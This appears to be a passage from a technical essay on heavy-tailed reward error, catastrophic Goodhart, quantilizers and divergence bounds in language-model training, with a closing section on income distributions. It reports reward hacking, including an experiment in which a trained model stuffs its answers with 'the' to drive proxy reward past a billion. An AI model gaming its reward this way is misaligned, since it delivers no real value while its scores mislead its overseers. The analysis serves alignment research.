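Even when the mean exists, samples may estimate it badly. Under a power law, the costliest fraction s of actions contributes a share s^(1−1/α) of the mean. With α = 1.1, the costliest 1 in 3,000 actions contribute 48% of the mean, and an audit of 3,000 samples has a 37% chance of including none of them. The audit would need about 200 trillion samples to reduce the share it has a 37% chance of missing to 5%. Under an exponential distribution, the costliest 1 in 3,000 actions contribute only 0.3% of the mean.

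### Large gains at almost no divergence

Heavy tails are more dangerous for methods that limit KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines this for language models trained on a learned reward with a KL penalty. Its proxy utility is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error.

Their first theorem shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with both an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The proof raises the chance of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, while leaving the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. This adds at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/P(U > t)). For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to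 zero as t increases.

The table applies this construction to the two distributions with mean 1, choosing c so that the new mean is about 11.

| Threshold t | KL divergence, power law (exponent 2) | KL divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00008 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the power-law agent exceeds the threshold in only 5 choices per million and otherwise behaves like its reference. If the enormous scores come from error, the agent's true value barely changes while its average proxy utility rises elevenfold. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", which means that optimisation achieves nothing of value and doesn't imply that it does harm.

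Kwa and colleagues define light-tailed distributions to include the exponential, and their second theorem shows that for these distributions a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean. A third theorem extends the first to language models, where each step adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. These theorems show that bad policies exist, but they don't establish whether training finds one. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the reward and the divergence would more probably both grow large, which might leave room for real gains.

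A quantilizer rules out the construction, which makes the rare choices 20 million times as likely in the last row. To reach a mean of 11 under the power law, a quantilizer needs q = 1/121. Its KL divergence is then 4.8 nats, compared with 0.00008 for the construction, but it makes no action more than 121 times as likely.

Other limits lie between these two. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as the order approaches 1. As the order grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which is ln(1/q) for a quantilizer. The paper covers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to a change of scale. A normal tail has θ = 2, an exponential tail has θ = 1, and θ below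 1 allows heavy tails. For every positive θ, a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in reward.

The gain from best-of-n sampling then grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ), apart from constants. Squaring n doubles this quantity for an exponential tail (θ = 1) and quadruples it for θ = 1/2. Power laws have heavier tails than this family allows. A cap on the density ratio still limits their gains, as the first table shows.

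A strategy adapted from one of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows why the exponential is a borderline case for KL divergence. An agent takes the best of n draws with probability 1/ln n, and a single random draw otherwise. Its KL divergence from the reference stays below 1 nat for every n. If the reward is exponential with mean 1, the agent's average gain stays close to 1. With the heavier tail of θ = 1/2, the gain grows without limit, roughly as ln n.

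All these bounds concern the proxy. They limit how far the score can rise, but not how much of the rise is real.

### Selecting above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues also study the true value obtained when an agent chooses at random among actions whose score exceeds a threshold. They suggest this as a model of an agent that takes any acceptable action. The same rule describes a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that an action drawn from the reference distribution exceeds the threshold. Both of their results assume that value and error are independent.

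In the first result, the error is "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent subexponential errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. If the tail of true value is also sufficiently lighter than that of the error, the mean value of the selected actions returns to its original level as the threshold rises, because a huge score is then nearly always due to a huge error, which carries no information about value.

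The second result requires the error's tail to fall so fast that the chance of exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding t, approaches zero as t grows. Normal errors satisfy this. If true value also has a finite mean and no upper limit, its mean among the selected actions rises without limit.

Kwa and colleagues ran simulations with up to 65,536 draws. They set the standard deviation of true value to twice that of the error whenever the error's standard deviation was finite. With normal errors, true value kept rising as the number of draws grew. With lognormal or moderately heavy-tailed errors, it began to decline after a hundred to a thousand draws in five of six cases. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has no finite mean, it never rose appreciably.

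El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when a proxy's error follows a power law and has a thicker tail than the goal, proxy and goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores. Their results suggest that with power-law errors, q should be no smaller than roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal under the reference distribution. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about the top half, and with 0.99, about the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% (q = 0.01) would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

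### Exponential value and exponential error

Neither of the two threshold results covers a pure exponential error. The ratio of the chance of exceeding t + 1 to the chance of exceeding t is the same for every t, so it never approaches zero. The exponential distribution is also not subexponential, because when the sum of two exponential errors is large, both errors usually contribute substantially to it.

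Suppose true value is exponential with mean 1, and the error is independent and exponential with mean 2. (Subtracting 2 from every score would make the average error zero without changing the ranking.) An action of value v exceeds a threshold t if its error exceeds t − v, which for v below t has probability e^(−(t−v)/2). Among the selected actions, the density of v is therefore proportional to

e^(−v) · e^(−(t−v)/2) = e^(−t/2) · e^(−v/2).

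The threshold affects only the constant in front. As t grows, the selected true values approach an exponential distribution with mean 2, so selection can at most double the mean true value. The table compares this result with those for two other kinds of independent error, with true value still exponential with mean 1.

| Fraction q | Mean value, normal error (standard deviation 1) | Mean value, exponential error (mean 2) | Mean value, power-law error (exponent 2, mean 1) |
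|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.0001 | 9.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With the power-law error, mean value peaks at about 3.2 when the quantilizer keeps roughly the top 3%, and falls as it keeps less. With the exponential error, cutting q from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the average score from 12.6 to 21.8, but almost all of the increase is error. The same cut makes the limit on hidden cost 100 times looser.

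The ceiling depends on the sizes of value and error. If the error has mean m above 1, mean value approaches m/(m − 1), which is 11 for m = 1.1 and about 1.1 for m = 10. If m is 1 or less, mean value rises without limit. So knowing that both tails are exponential isn't enough to tell whether further selection helps.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a parallel result for a goal spread uniformly between 0 and 1. With an independent exponential error, the expected goal stops rising once the threshold passes 1. For an error of mean 0.1, their formula gives an expected goal of 0.90 when the agent keeps the top 10%, and a smaller q does not raise it.

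The exponential case also exposes a gap in Kwa and colleagues' fourth theorem. It states that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then mean value under the best policy rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The best policy is an exponential tilt of strength β, where 1/β is the weight of the penalty. In the present example, tilting gives

mean value = 1/(1 − β) and mean error = 1/(1/2 − β).

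At β = 0.25 these are 1.33 and 4, and at β = 0.49 they are 1.96 and 100. For β ≥ 1/2 the tilt does not exist, because its probabilities would sum to infinity. An agent can then make its penalised score arbitrarily high by increasing the error alone, so there is no best policy. Mean value under the best policy never reaches 2, although both distributions meet the theorem's conditions. The proof assumes that the tilt exists at every strength. This is true if both tails fall faster than every exponential, and the conclusion then holds.

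The tilt always exists on a finite list of actions, but a strong tilt favours the highest scores on the list, so the result depends on where the list ends. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward also prevents catastrophic Goodhart. However, bounding a trading agent's reward would remove its incentive to seek very large gains and avoid very large losses.

A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so compressing them has no effect. But if designers clip every score in the top 10% to the same value and break ties at random, a 0.01-quantilizer behaves like a 0.1-quantilizer. This would prevent the collapse at very small q in the power-law column of the table.

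### When error depends on value

Independence is a favorable assumption. If it holds, selection cannot lower mean value, since a more valuable action is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a less valuable one. Without independence, light tails may not prevent a drop in mean value, and heavy tails can cause a serious one.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when value lies between −1 and 1, and is otherwise zero. Very high scores come almost entirely from actions with values in this range, because only these have large errors. As the threshold rises, mean value approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because the actions in this range with the highest values need the least error to pass. Their point still stands, because with independent normal errors mean value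 would grow without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of value in both cases.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a worse case, in which true value is exponential with mean 1 and large errors are more likely when value is low. Averaged over all values, the error follows a power law. Selecting for a higher score, the sum of value and error, then drives mean value towards zero. If the power law's exponent is 2 and the smallest error is 1, the actions that score above 100, about 1 in 10,000, have a mean value of about 0.0001, compared with 1 for actions chosen at random.

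Perhaps surprisingly, a lighter error tail makes the decline at a given threshold faster. Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider the case where value and error are jointly normal. If value has the larger variance, mean value keeps rising whatever the correlation. So knowing the tails is enough in the normal case, but in the heavy-tailed case designers also need to know which actions have the large errors.

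### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two reward models. They first scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 tokens chosen uniformly at random. The scores from the smaller model, based on Pythia 1.4B, looked approximately normal. The scores from Starling 7B-alpha had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but an outlier made it unclear whether the tail was heavier than exponential. They then used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat, and these scores looked roughly normal.

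Starling's scores therefore had a clearly light tail under a learned reference, Llama, and an ambiguous tail under a uniform, maximum-entropy reference. This result comes from one reward model, and the texts also differed in length, but it is a reason to measure tails under the reference the agent will use.

The measurements are of the whole score, but Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since heavy tails in value and error would rarely cancel. However, 16,000 samples provide little information about events rarer than 1 in 16,000. Zhang and colleagues also say that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they created heavy tails artificially for their experiments.

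Kwa and colleagues did the same in a training experiment. They treated one reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the language model wrote reasonable text but used "the" somewhat too often. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion, even though the training procedure adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. The experiment shows that training can find such policies when the error is heavy-tailed, but not that ordinary reward models have such errors.

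Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and value are related, because earlier experiments found that quality declined under heavy optimisation of small reward models, and independent light-tailed errors would not cause that decline.

### Incomes

Economists have a much longer record of incomes, whose average is easy to calculate and whose tail matters. *Colloquium: Statistical mechanics of money, wealth, and income* (Yakovenko and Rosser, 2009) reviews data from United States tax returns. In 1997, an exponential curve fitted the incomes of 97% of the population, up to about $120,000. The incomes of the other 3% followed a power law.

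Ludwig and Yakovenko (2021), in *Physics-inspired analysis of the two-class income distribution in the USA*, report that in 2018 the power law began at about $185,000 and had an exponent of 1.42. It covered about 4% of the population, who received 34% of all income.

A statistician who knew only that the mean income in 2018 was $78,000, and who maximised entropy, would get an exponential distribution with 1 person in 370,000 above $1 million. The fitted power law puts about 1 in 275 there, over 1,300 times as many. The exponential distribution also overestimates ordinary incomes, because high incomes pull up the mean. Its median is $54,000, while the actual median was $41,000.

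Ludwig and Yakovenko explain the two parts by how incomes change. If wages rise and fall by amounts that do not depend on their level, the result is an exponential distribution. Investment income changes by percentages, which produces a power law. *World personal income distribution evolution measured by purchasing power parity exchange rates* (2025) notes that log-normal and gamma curves can also fit the lower part, so the exponential fit does not prove this explanation. But the explanation suggests that an exponential model of harm is most likely to fail when losses grow in proportion to their size. This happens when a trader borrows to recover lost money, but not when the trader pays a fixed fee for each mistake.

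The upper tail also changes over time. Yakovenko and Rosser report that its exponent fell from 1.8 in 1983 to 1.4 in 2000, while the lower part kept its shape. That change raises the share of people in the upper group who earn more than ten times the group's minimum income from 1.6% to 4%, so an accurate estimate of this share from 1983 would have been too low by 2000.

### Choosing a heavier tail

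A defender of maximum entropy can reply that none of this counts against the principle, only against fixing an ordinary mean. Fixing the mean logarithm gives a power law. Another option is to keep the ordinary mean and replace Shannon's entropy with the one that the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988:

H_r = (1 − Σ p(a)^r)/(r − 1).

As the index r approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. With equal weights and a fixed mean cost, the method of Lagrange multipliers now makes p(a)^(r−1), instead of ln p(a), a straight-line function of cost. For r between 1/2 and 1, the solution for costs with no upper limit is

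p(a) ∝ (1 + b·c(a))^(−1/(1−r)),

where the mean determines b. The tail is a power law with exponent r/(1 − r). The table shows three distributions of cost, all with a mean of 1.

| Index r | Tail | Chance of a cost above 10 | Chance of a cost above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shannon) | Exponential | 0.0045% | e^(−1000) |
| 2/3 | Power law, exponent 2 | 0.83% | 1 in 1 million |
| 11/21 | Power law, exponent 1.1 | 0.62% | 1 in 25,000 |

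The known mean is the same in every row, so designers cannot use it to choose an index. They must already know how heavy the tail is, and maximising entropy then only reproduces that assumption. A designer building a sampler can pick any row for the stated cost, and would presumably pick the lightest tail. Not knowing the tail becomes a problem when the distribution models something the designer did not build.

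A Tsallis index other than 1 can also make unrelated choices statistically dependent. In the earlier example with two trading accounts, each risky 20% of the time, maximizing Shannon entropy gives a 4% chance that both are risky. With r = 2/3 the chance is 5.4%, although nothing in the example connects the accounts.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) select among a language model's answers using a divergence based on Tsallis's formula, whose index can move the rule from an exponential tilt to a more cautious linear weighting. To adapt the rule to the tail, they first estimate the tail for each prompt from the highest scores in the sample. Across 500 prompts, the estimates ranged from light to heavy, so no single index suited them all. Their scores are bounded, and "heavy" here means that many answers score close to the maximum. They warn that the estimate can be very noisy with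 fewer than 50 samples.

Income researchers also use more than one average. *Pareto's Limits* (2024) describes a maximum-entropy method that uses the number of taxpayers and their total income in each tax bracket. It produces a separate exponential piece for each bracket, and together the pieces can follow a heavy tail as far as the brackets extend. Designers could do the same with proxy scores or recorded losses, but not with a hidden cost, because nobody has recorded it.
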